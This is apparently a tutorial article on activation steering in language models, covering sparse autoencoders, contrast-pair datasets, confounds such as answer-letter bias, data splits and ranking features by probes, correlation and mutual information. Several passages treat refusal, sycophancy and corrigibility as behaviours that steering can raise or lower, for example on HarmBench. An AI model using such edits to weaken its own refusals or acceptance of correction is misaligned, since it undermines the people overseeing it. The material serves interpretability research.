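# Activation steering in two stages: finding features that correlate with a behaviour, then testing them by intervention

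## What activation steering is and why it has two stages

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs, called activations. It leaves the model's weights and the prompt unchanged. Researchers use steering to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, to change the sentiment of a text, or to pull the text towards a topic. Most methods first look for a quantity inside the model that correlates with the behaviour, then change that quantity to see whether the behaviour changes too. The second step is necessary because the first often finds quantities that don't affect the output.

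### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces text one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

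Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{feedforward}_l$$

The residual stream is this running total. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector, then converts the scores into next-token probabilities. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and adds that a single layer typically contributes only a small fraction of it. An edit to the residual stream can therefore affect everything the model computes afterwards, which makes the stream a natural place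 to steer.

### What adding a direction does

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. Researchers take particular directions to stand for concepts or behaviours because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combines this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than thousands of such directions.

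Steering along a direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$ means replacing the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha d$ and letting the model continue. The effect is easiest to calculate after the last layer, leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply there. If $u$ is the output vector for the token "wedding", the score of "wedding" rises by $\alpha\,(u \cdot d)$. For example, if $u \cdot d = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 4$, the score rises by 2, and the odds of "wedding" against any token whose score did not change rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Finding the effect of steering at an earlier layer requires running the model, because every later layer computes on the shifted vector.

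In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings. They ran the model on the word "weddings" and on a blank prompt, subtracted the blank prompt's activations from those for "weddings", and added the difference to the residual stream at layer 16. Over about 500,000 tokens of web text, the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly wedding-related, while those that fell most had no common theme and moved much less. When they varied the layer, more than 90% of steered completions at the best layer contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Counting words from a list is a generous measure of success, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the vector had an effect.

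### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to control a model's output. Prompting changes the input, and anyone who can use the model can do it. Fine-tuning retrains the weights on examples, so the change persists until someone restores the old weights. Steering needs access to the model's internals but no retraining, and one can adjust its strength or switch it off from one request to the next.

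Prompting is hard to beat as a way to control a model's output. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of activation edit on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 210 open-ended prompts. The edits often made the text less coherent, and overall they did worse than simple prompting. Turner and colleagues report a case where steering did better. It lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an older open model, from 0.134 to 0.112, whereas a prompting baseline reused from earlier work scored 0.200. But OPT was not trained to follow instructions, so this is a weak test of prompting. The case for steering would be fairly weak if control were the only aim, but steering can also be used as an experiment to test a claim about what some part of the model does.

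### Sparse autoencoders

Such a claim needs a direction to be about. Researchers can compute one from labelled examples, as Turner and colleagues did with a pair of prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead supplies a whole dictionary of directions without any labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. For an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$, Lieberum and colleagues write the encoder and decoder as

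$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives each feature an activation, $f_i(x)$, that measures how strongly it fires. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, or everything below a learned threshold in the version that Lieberum and colleagues use. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the sum of these directions, each weighted by its feature's activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on feature activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token.

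A toy case has activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three features: "wedding" with direction (1, 0), "apology" with (0, 1) and "contract law" with (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same three directions, subtract 0.5 from each dot product and set negative results to zero, and let the decoder's constant be zero. For the activation (3, 2):

- "wedding" gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5;
- "apology" gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5;
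- "contract law" gets −3.4 − 0.5 = −3.9, which becomes 0.

The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 1.5), which is close but not equal to the original. Steering towards apology with strength 2 means adding 2 × (0, 1) to the original, which gives (3, 4) and raises the apology feature from 1.5 to 3.5. Subtracting 1.5 × (0, 1) instead gives (3, 0.5) and lowers the apology feature to zero, while "wedding" stays at 2.5.

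Real dictionaries are vastly larger. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder is a good reason to add a decoder direction to the original activation rather than substitute the SAE's reconstruction for it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), an SAE study of the personas that a model can adopt, steers in this way:

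$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \cdot m_f \cdot W_{\text{dec}}[f]$$

Here $m_f$ is the highest activation of feature $f$ in the study's text collection, so a strength of 2 steers at twice that maximum.

SAE features come without labels, so a person or another language model has to label each one by reading the passages that activate it. The label describes when the feature is active, and is a guess about what the feature does.

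### The two stages

In stage one, researchers record activations on many inputs or responses, note whether the behaviour occurred in each, and rank features or directions by how strongly they correlate with it. The highest-ranked become candidates for stage two, in which researchers change a candidate while the model generates and measure whether the behaviour changes. For every feature they interpret, Templeton and colleagues likewise claim both that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature produces the relevant behaviour. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) automates both stages, using correlation as a heuristic for selecting features and intervention as the causal test.

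Stage one ranks the features to narrow the list for stage two, because intervening on every feature would take too much computation. *Many Are My Names* uses 72 generations to test each feature. One standard set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has roughly 16,000 features at each of 26 layers, so testing them all at that rate would take about 30 million generations, not counting tests of features in combination.

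Skipping the second stage takes less work, but correlation can't distinguish a feature that causes a behaviour from one that merely occurs alongside it. Suppose a model receives 100 prompts and refuses 50. A feature is active on 45 of the refused prompts and 5 of the others, a correlation of 0.8. At least three causal structures could produce these counts.

| Structure | Causal diagram | Refusals once the feature is forced off |
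|---|---|---|
| Driver | prompt → feature → refusal | fall |
| Common cause | feature ← prompt content → refusal | stay at 50 |
| Unread record | feature ← refusal computation → refusal | stay at 50 |

In the driver structure, later layers turn the feature's activity into a refusal. With a common cause, the feature might respond to words about weapons while a separate mechanism responds to the harmful request, and prompts that contain one usually contain the other. With an unread record, the model has already computed that it will refuse and writes a trace of this into the residual stream, but no later layer uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations "epiphenomenal", meaning that a linear classifier can read them but they have no causal connection to the output.

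More prompts do not help distinguish the three structures, since they only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. The order of events does not help either, because in all three the feature is active before the refusal appears in the text. Better-matched data can remove some common causes, for instance by including harmless prompts that mention weapons, but it cannot rule out an unread record, which follows the behaviour however carefully one chooses the prompts.

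Intervention works because the researcher, rather than the prompt, sets the feature's value. The feature's usual causes no longer affect it, so any change in refusals must result from changing the feature. If refusals fall when the feature is turned off, the driver diagram is right, at least in part. If they stay at 50, the feature is more likely to be a bystander, and its other effects hint at which kind. Turning off a weapons-vocabulary feature should still change what the model writes about, whereas turning off an unread record should change nothing.

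Even perfect knowledge of the directions would not establish causation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits SAEs against features whose true directions are known. In one configuration the match was perfect, with a precision of 1.00, but the paper still classes the result as correlational. A decoder direction can be exactly right even if the encoder never activates it when the true feature is present. The matching score also ignores sign, so a direction and its opposite score equally well, even though steering along them pushes the model in opposite ways.

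This problem has also been observed in practice. Bhalla and colleagues use Wattenberg and Viégas's term "predict/control discrepancy" for the observation that the features that best predict a behaviour are not the same as the ones that steer it.

### Where the recipe came from

The find-then-intervene pattern is older than current language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network processes text one step at a time and carries a summary forward, which in this case consisted of 4,096 units. They then fitted a linear classifier to these units to separate positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero. According to OpenAI's own account, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*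 (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive of sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

The finding so far was a correlation, though a remarkable one. The researchers then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text, and it wrote positive or negative reviews to match. Their evidence is a table of random samples, and the control was imperfect, since reviews generated with the unit at −1 sometimes contained praise. They suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

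Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, turned the two steps into separate phases with separate measurements. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing against a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. In the dissection phase they marked the pixels where a unit was strongly active and compared them with a map of the pixels that showed, say, a tree. The score was the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area. In the intervention phase they forced a set of units $U$ off, or on at a fixed level, and measured how much of the object $c$ appeared in each case:

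$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

Here $s_c$ indicates whether the object is present at a given place in the image. The units with the best overlap might not have the largest effect, so they searched for the effective set directly. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test one by one, so they used an optimisation that adjusts all the units at once.

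Some of the interventions worked very well. Switching off 20 units picked out by eye as sources of visual glitches improved a standard measure of distance from real images from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Other interventions worked only partly or only in some contexts. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only shrank tables and chairs. Forcing door units on added a door to a building but nothing to the sky, apparently because later layers suppress objects that do not fit their surroundings. A unit that has no effect in one context may therefore still have a causal role in another.

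The two-stage method reached language-model steering in 2023, when Turner and colleagues computed steering vectors from pairs of prompts. They report that Li and colleagues independently used probes to find attention heads that behave differently on true and false statements, then steered the model towards the truth. Zou and colleagues' "representation engineering" followed soon after. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites both Bau and colleagues (2018) and Turner and colleagues for the standard method of steering by adding a vector.

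## Collecting the data

Stage one requires the model's activations on examples where the behaviour occurs and examples where it does not. The choice of examples limits what a direction can represent, because the difference in mean activations reflects everything that differs between the two groups, including unintended differences. Example formats vary in how much they hold fixed between the groups and in how much writing or labelling they require.

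### From a single prompt pair to scored responses

The easiest way to start is with one pair of prompts, such as the "weddings" and blank prompts of Turner and colleagues. They pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart to subtract. This takes two runs of the model and almost no writing, but the resulting vector contains every difference between the two texts, and a single pair gives no way to average out the irrelevant ones.

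Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each of their contrast pairs starts from a question with two possible answers. One question, on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change), asks whether the model consents to speaking in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. One prompt in the pair ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the opposite letter. The steering vector is the average difference at the letter:

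$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\left[a(p, c_+) - a(p, c_-)\right]$$

Here $a(p,c)$ is the activation at the final letter when question $p$ ends with answer $c$. The two prompts are identical up to that letter, so the content of the question cancels.

Computing a vector takes under five minutes on one GPU, and most of the work is writing the questions. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours. Most came from existing Anthropic datasets, and GPT-4 wrote the ones for hallucination and refusal. In their example, the model goes on to justify whichever answer the prompt ends with, which suggests that a single letter is enough to put it into the corresponding state.

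Some concepts have no natural pair of answers. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) instead contrasts two words, each represented by a list of clues that evoke it without naming it. The lists for BANK and TREASURY share clues that fit both words, such as "money", and differ in clues like "teller" and "bonds". A language model writes and filters the clues.

An ordinary labelled dataset can also supply the contrast. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) run the model on multiple-choice questions and sort them by whether it answered correctly. Their simplest version compares the questions it got right with those it got wrong. If it correctly answers a question about the colour of a tiger's fur but not one about the capital of France, the difference between those prompts includes tigers and France. Another version uses only the questions it got wrong, and compares each question followed by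 the correct answer ("What is the capital of France? Paris") with the same question followed by the model's wrong answer. The question is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. But every positive example ends with an answer the model did not give, so the vector could partly represent unexpected text.

The two versions that pair questions with single answers give a cleaner contrast and beat the simplest version on 13 of 15 behavioural tasks, but the simplest version had the largest average gain on moral judgement. The whole procedure takes about 100 seconds.

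In all of these formats, the text comes from a source other than the model's normal generation. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, use responses that the model writes itself. The model answers the same questions under two opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), one asking for a trait such as sycophancy and the other asking for its opposite. A second model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, so that researchers can discard responses that don't follow the instruction. With $k$ pairs of system prompts, $q$ questions and $r$ sampled responses to each, this takes $2kqr$ generations and the same number of scores. Four pairs, 25 questions and five samples would need 1,000 of each. The responses are closer to what the model writes in use, but the instructions also differ between the groups, so the vector may partly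 represent having received an instruction.

Outcome labels remove the need for pairs. Cho and colleagues let the model respond to each prompt once and score the finished response. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the score records whether the answer is correct. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a small classifier records whether the model refused. Any task with an automatic grader can supply such data, and nobody has to define the opposite of the behaviour. But the successes and failures come from different prompts. Correct answers will come more often from easy questions, so a feature that responds to easy questions will correlate with correctness.

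Before any of these steps, methods that use SAE features need someone to run the model over a large body of unlabelled text, record the activations and train a separate SAE on them for each layer. This only has to be done once, and later users can skip it if the SAEs are published. Cho and colleagues use Gemma Scope and LLaMA Scope, which they describe as the only open releases that cover every residual-stream layer. They also apply the Gemma SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. If a model has no published SAEs, training them could easily take more compute than all the other steps combined. The choice of text also matters, because a behaviour that hardly ever occurs in it may not get a feature of its own.

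### Which tokens to record

A response of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at each layer, and the prompt produces more. A method has to use the activation from one position or combine activations from several.

Only activations from the response can distinguish between different responses to the same prompt. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations on a prompt are the same whatever the model writes next. Suppose a model answers one question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and gets it right six times. A probe trained on the prompt activations cannot distinguish the six right answers from the four wrong ones, because those activations are identical in all ten cases. At most, it could predict the model's 60% chance of success on this question. Cho and colleagues describe this as the difference between input processing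 and output production, and they select features from generated tokens because steering is meant to change the output.

Activations recorded on generated tokens include the behaviour itself. Once a model has written "I cannot", a feature that fires on the word "cannot" will predict refusal almost perfectly, even if it had no part in the decision to refuse. Recording at the last prompt token avoids this problem. The model computes its first output token there, so the activation combines information from the whole prompt with what the model has already worked out about its reply. It misses anything determined later in the reply, such as an error in the fifth line of a calculation.

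Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of constructing contrast pairs for Llama 2 7B Chat. In some, the prompt already contained the answer, and they recorded activations at the answer token. In the others, they recorded at the last prompt token and created the contrast with opposed instructions, opposed worked examples, or both. On average over 36 datasets, all seven methods produced vectors that steered the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions by different methods had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The prompts and the recording position changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. It still suggests that steering successfully on average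 is weak evidence that a vector represents the behaviour and little else.

A method that uses several token positions also needs a way to combine their activations. Cui and Chen tried averaging over all the prompt tokens, found the results unpromising and went back to using the last token. For longer responses, Cho and colleagues take each SAE feature's highest activation over the generated tokens, because a feature that fires on three tokens out of 200 nearly disappears in an average.

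### How many examples are enough

A few hundred pairs seem to be enough to fix the direction of a mean-difference vector. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied so widely that the noise hid differences between the seven prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated random draws had cosine similarities above 0.99, though that figure is somewhat inflated because two draws of 500 from a dataset of 1,000 share about half their examples. Vectors from different prompt types had low similarity to one another, which shows that adding more pairs of the same type will not make the direction better.

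Choosing among SAE features takes more data, partly because with over 400,000 features some will correlate with the outcome by chance. Cho and colleagues give 100 samples as the working minimum and about 4,000 as the number for stable selection. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds and measured how much the steered model's score varied:

| Benchmark | Samples for selection | Steered score (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
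|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4,000 | 55.48 | 0.59 |
| HarmBench | 108 | 73.75 | 8.84 |

The two standard deviations are not quite comparable. MMLU has a fixed test set, so only the training samples changed with the seed. For HarmBench, each seed split all the prompts into 27% for training, 3% for validation and 70% for testing, so the test questions changed too. The unsteered model's score does not depend on the training samples, so its variation shows roughly how much the change in test questions matters. Its standard deviation was 2.78 points on HarmBench and 0.04 on MMLU. If the two sources of variation are independent, removing the test set's contribution leaves $\sqrt{8.84^2 - 2.78^2} \approx 8.4$ points, so most of the instability on HarmBench comes from something other than the changing test questions.

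That could be due to the small sample, but the tasks also differ. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a HarmBench response can run to 512. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 24.43 points with 1,000 samples, far higher than on HarmBench despite nearly ten times as much data. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the limits of applying the same steering at every step of a calculation. The better evidence for using 4,000 samples comes only from MMLU, where adding more brought diminishing returns. It is probably best to treat 4,000 as a guide for this method on short answers, and to repeat the selection with several seeds for anything else.

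### A confounded dataset and how to balance it

Extra data cannot remove a difference that runs through every example. Suppose that in 100 contrast pairs the answer that shows the behaviour is always "A". Let the activation at the answer letter have two numbers once the content of the question has cancelled. The first is +3 after "A" and −3 after "B". The second is +1 if the answer shows the behaviour and −1 if it does not. Each pair then contributes

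$$(3, 1) - (-3, -1) = (6, 2)$$

The average over the 100 pairs is also (6, 2), a vector that points mostly towards the letter "A". It would still score well on test questions with the same pattern. If both numbers count equally towards the model's preference for the intended answer, steering raises that preference by 6 + 2 = 8 when the intended answer is "A". When the intended answer is "B", steering changes the preference by −6 + 2 = −4, because the letter part still favours "A".

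Balancing means making "B" the intended answer in half the pairs. Those pairs contribute (−3, 1) − (3, −1) = (−6, 2), and the letter part cancels in the average:

| Pairs whose intended answer is "A" | Mean difference | Letter's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | (6, 2) | 90% |
| 75 of 100 | (3, 2) | 69% |
| 50 of 100 | (0, 2) | 0% |

The simplest way to balance the answer letters exactly is to use every question twice, with the options swapped. Assigning the letters at random works less well in small datasets, because it typically leaves a letter component of about $6/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. This is 0.6 for 100 pairs but 2 for nine pairs, which is as large as the behaviour component.

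The test questions also need to be balanced, and the results for "A" and "B" need to be reported separately. On a balanced test set, the confounded vector has an average effect of (8 − 4)/2 = 2, the same as the clean vector, so only the separate results show that the confounded vector makes half the answers worse.

The toy case assumes that the effects of the letter and the behaviour add up, which may not be true of real activations, but the confound does occur in real models. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer position always separate by letter. They therefore plotted the activations in two dimensions and looked for a second separation, by behaviour, which appeared from about a third of the way through the layers. If a dataset's activations separate only by letter, its vector is unlikely to be very useful.

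Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a larger scale in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They built directions from activations recorded just before the answer, using prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. When A means expected and C means normal, a direction from taboo to expected should favour A if it encodes the meaning and C if it encodes the letter.

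Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the steering directions mostly tracked the answer letter rather than its meaning. With the original letters, steering widened the log-probability gap between the target answer and its alternative by 4.63. Under the five other assignments of letters to answers, it still widened the gap between the old letters by 3.00 to 4.13. When the gap was measured by the correct meanings, the change ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so in some cases steering pushed the model away from the intended judgement. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues on spurious dependence in steering.

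The result doesn't hold for every model or dataset. When a further test also varied the answer symbols and the order of the rows, meaning had more effect than the letter in one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger effect under all five reassignments. The layer may explain part of the difference between the datasets, because the Social Chemistry 101 directions came from earlier layers in three of the four models, and the letter effect on NormBank was also weaker at earlier layers.

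Recording activations before the options appear also keeps the option letters out of the direction. When Gao and colleagues took the direction from the end of the scenario instead, the letter effect, this time measured in probability, fell from 0.218 to 0.004. This shows that the direction no longer encoded the letter, but not that it steers the judgement. They also built a balanced version for three options by averaging the directions from all six assignments of letters to meanings.

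Length is harder to balance because researchers can't swap it between two responses. If sycophantic replies average 120 words and honest ones 60, researchers can compare only replies of similar length, or compute the mean difference within each band of lengths and average the results. For outcome labels, they can sample several responses to each prompt and compare successes with failures on the same prompt, so that easy questions don't dominate the successes. Matching by length or by prompt discards data, and neither helps with a confound that researchers haven't thought of.

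### Why selection, tuning and testing need separate data

Researchers first select a direction or a set of features, then tune settings such as the layer and the steering strength. Both steps favour choices that happen to do well on the data used, so a fair measurement of the effect needs examples kept out of both steps. Researchers usually select on a training split, tune on a validation split and measure the final result on a test split.

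Choosing the best layer and strength on the same questions used to report the result can inflate the score considerably. Suppose a vector has no effect, and the model gives the intended answer to half of all yes/no questions. On 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If someone tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, and the errors are independent, the best score will be about 63% on average. Reporting that score would make a useless vector appear to produce a 13-point gain. On real data the errors are correlated because every combination is tested on the same questions, so the inflation is smaller but doesn't vanish.

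Tuning the steering strength on the training split causes a similar problem, because the direction already fits the quirks of those examples. Steering will look more effective on them than on other prompts, and the chosen strength may be wrong for new prompts.

Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors on one set of questions, then used the same 50 held-out questions to choose the layer and measure the effect. This probably biased their results only modestly, since neighbouring layers worked best for all seven behaviours, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Cui and Chen built the vector on a training split, chose the layer and strength on a validation split, and measured the effect on a test split.

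Each split also has to be large enough for its purpose. The 3% of HarmBench that Cho and colleagues set aside for validation is about 12 prompts, so one response changes the validation score by 8 points. When they used this split to decide which features to keep, the final score varied by 20.20 points across seeds, compared with 8.84 when they skipped that step.

A random split can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. If two NormBank entries about cooking on a boat were separated this way, the test would partly measure memory of the training examples. Gao and colleagues therefore put all entries with the same setting and behaviour in the same split.

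A test split from the same source does not protect against confounds, because it contains the same ones. If "A" is always the intended answer in training, it will be in testing as well. The final test should therefore include prompts in the format where the steering will be used. When Gao and colleagues rebuilt published vectors for Llama 2, the refusal vector strongly raised the score of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic.

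## Ranking candidate features and directions

Once the activations are labelled, researchers need a way to rank the candidates by how promising they are. Some methods compute one direction per layer from the two labelled groups of activations. Others score each item in a fixed list of candidates, such as SAE features or attention heads. The choice of method matters because each one leaves out information that another uses.

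### Directions computed from two groups

The mean difference is the simplest rule. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation with the behaviour and $\mu_0$ the average without it, the candidate is

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Suppose two examples with the behaviour have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two without it have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the mean difference is (3, 0). Averaging the differences within contrast pairs gives the same vector, so this is also the rule Panickssery and colleagues used.

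Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the mean difference ignores how much the activations vary within each group. A gap of 3 counts the same whether the examples are close to their group's average or widely spread around it. The length of the mean-difference vector also depends on the scale of the activations, so it is a poor way to compare layers or models. In their experiments, the average variance per dimension within a group was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. It is better to compare directions by how well they separate held-out examples.

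A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that learns to read a label from activations. A logistic probe gives the behaviour a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$, and its weight vector $w$, scaled to length one, becomes the candidate direction. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, fit it by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

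where $y_i$ is +1 with the behaviour and −1 without it. The first term is small when every example lies well on the correct side of the boundary. The rule therefore rewards separating individual examples rather than averages, and because the weights also adjust for variation within the groups, they can point away from the mean difference.

The second term, which penalises large $w$, is necessary because an activation has thousands of numbers and a dataset often has fewer examples than that. In that case, some boundary usually separates the groups perfectly. Without the penalty, scaling up $w$ for that boundary would keep lowering the loss, so no finite $w$ would be best. Gao, Zhu and colleagues choose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ by accuracy on a validation split.

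On six models and six datasets, their probe classified 86.6% of test examples correctly at the best layer, about 4 percentage points more than the mean-difference direction did. They also recomputed the directions 20 times for half of the model-dataset pairs, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data. On average across layers, the mean-difference directions agreed with one another more closely than the probe directions did. The more accurate method can therefore be the less stable one, and neither accuracy nor stability measures how well a direction steers the model.

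Representation engineering, the approach of Zou and colleagues, uses a principal component of the paired differences. If $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, the first principal component is the unit vector along which the squared differences add up to the most:

$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\sum_i (v\cdot d_i)^2$$

In the example above, pairing (3, 1) with (1, 0) and (5, 1) with (1, 2) gives differences of (2, 1) and (4, −1). Without subtracting their average, the first principal component is about (0.99, −0.11), close to the direction of the mean difference. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and changes the component to (0.71, −0.71). This vector describes how the pairs differ from each other and omits most of what they share. Reversing the order within randomly chosen pairs beforehand largely avoids the problem, because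 it brings the average difference close to zero.

The rule squares the differences, so a few pairs with very large differences can dominate the result. It also scores $v$ and $-v$ equally, so researchers need the labels to decide which way to steer.

### Ranking attention heads by probe accuracy

An early language-model method used probes to choose where to steer. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted to find the heads most related to truthfulness. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and attached true and false answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs. They recorded every head's output at the last token, fitted one logistic probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs, and ranked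 the heads by accuracy on the remaining pairs, $V$:

$$s_{l,h}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{l,h}(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_{l,h}$ is the prediction of the probe on head $h$ of layer $l$, and the bracket equals 1 when the prediction is correct. The rule scores heads by how accurately a linear classifier can predict the label from them. It does not measure how strongly they affect the output.

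The probe on the best head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy, while probes on many other heads did no better than chance. Chance can't explain the top score. About 56% of the answers are false, so a probe that always predicts "false" would score 56%. With roughly 1,000 heads at that level, the highest score expected by chance would be only about 61% on a validation set of this size.

Li and colleagues then steered only the top-ranked heads, 48 in their chosen setting. Within each head they moved the activation along the mean difference, which worked better than moving it along the probe's weight vector. They measured success by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by declining to answer. This score was 30.5% without steering, 35.4% when they steered every head and 42.3% when they steered only the top-ranked ones.

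A more accurate probe does not necessarily give a more useful ranking. An alternative ranking used one probe trained on all the heads together and selected individual activation values by the size of their weights in the probe. This probe's accuracy was 84.4%, slightly higher than the best single head's, but steering the values it selected scored only 39.2%.

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaced the logistic probe with a small neural network, on the argument that more accurate probes would lead to a better choice of heads. A non-linear probe has no single weight vector to steer along, so the direction came from activations averaged over the last several tokens. A flexible probe can also pick up patterns that the model's later layers never extract, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret.

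### Scoring SAE features

SAE features already come with decoder directions, so the task is to choose among them. Cho and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between a feature's activation $z_i$ on each response and the outcome label $y$:

$$r_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(y)}}$$

Suppose a feature has values 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 on six responses with labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. The means are 1 and 0.5, the covariance is 0.5, and the variances are 4/3 and 1/4, so

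$$r=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{(4/3)(1/4)}}\approx 0.87$$

For labels of 0 and 1, the correlation is the feature's mean difference divided by its overall standard deviation, times a factor that depends only on how common each label is. It is therefore stronger for features that vary less within each group, and a feature's scale doesn't affect it. In the example, the feature fires on exactly the successful responses, but the correlation is below 1 because the strength varies from 1 to 3. Correlation also takes few resources to compute. Cho and colleagues keep running totals of $z$, $z^2$, $zy$, $y$ and $y^2$, so they don't need to store activations.

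Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, rank features by mutual information instead. They gave models questions along with a passage that contradicted the answer the model had memorised, then labelled each response by whether it followed the passage or the memory. Their method, SPARE, reads the features at the last input token and computes

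$$I(Z_i;Y)=\sum_{z,\,y}P(z,y)\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero when the feature and the label are independent and positive when they are dependent, whether or not the relationship is linear. It doesn't show which behaviour a feature goes with, so Zhao and colleagues determine this by comparing each selected feature's average in the two groups. In each layer, they keep the top features until these account for 1% of the layer's total mutual information in Gemma 2 9B, or 7% in Llama 3 8B.

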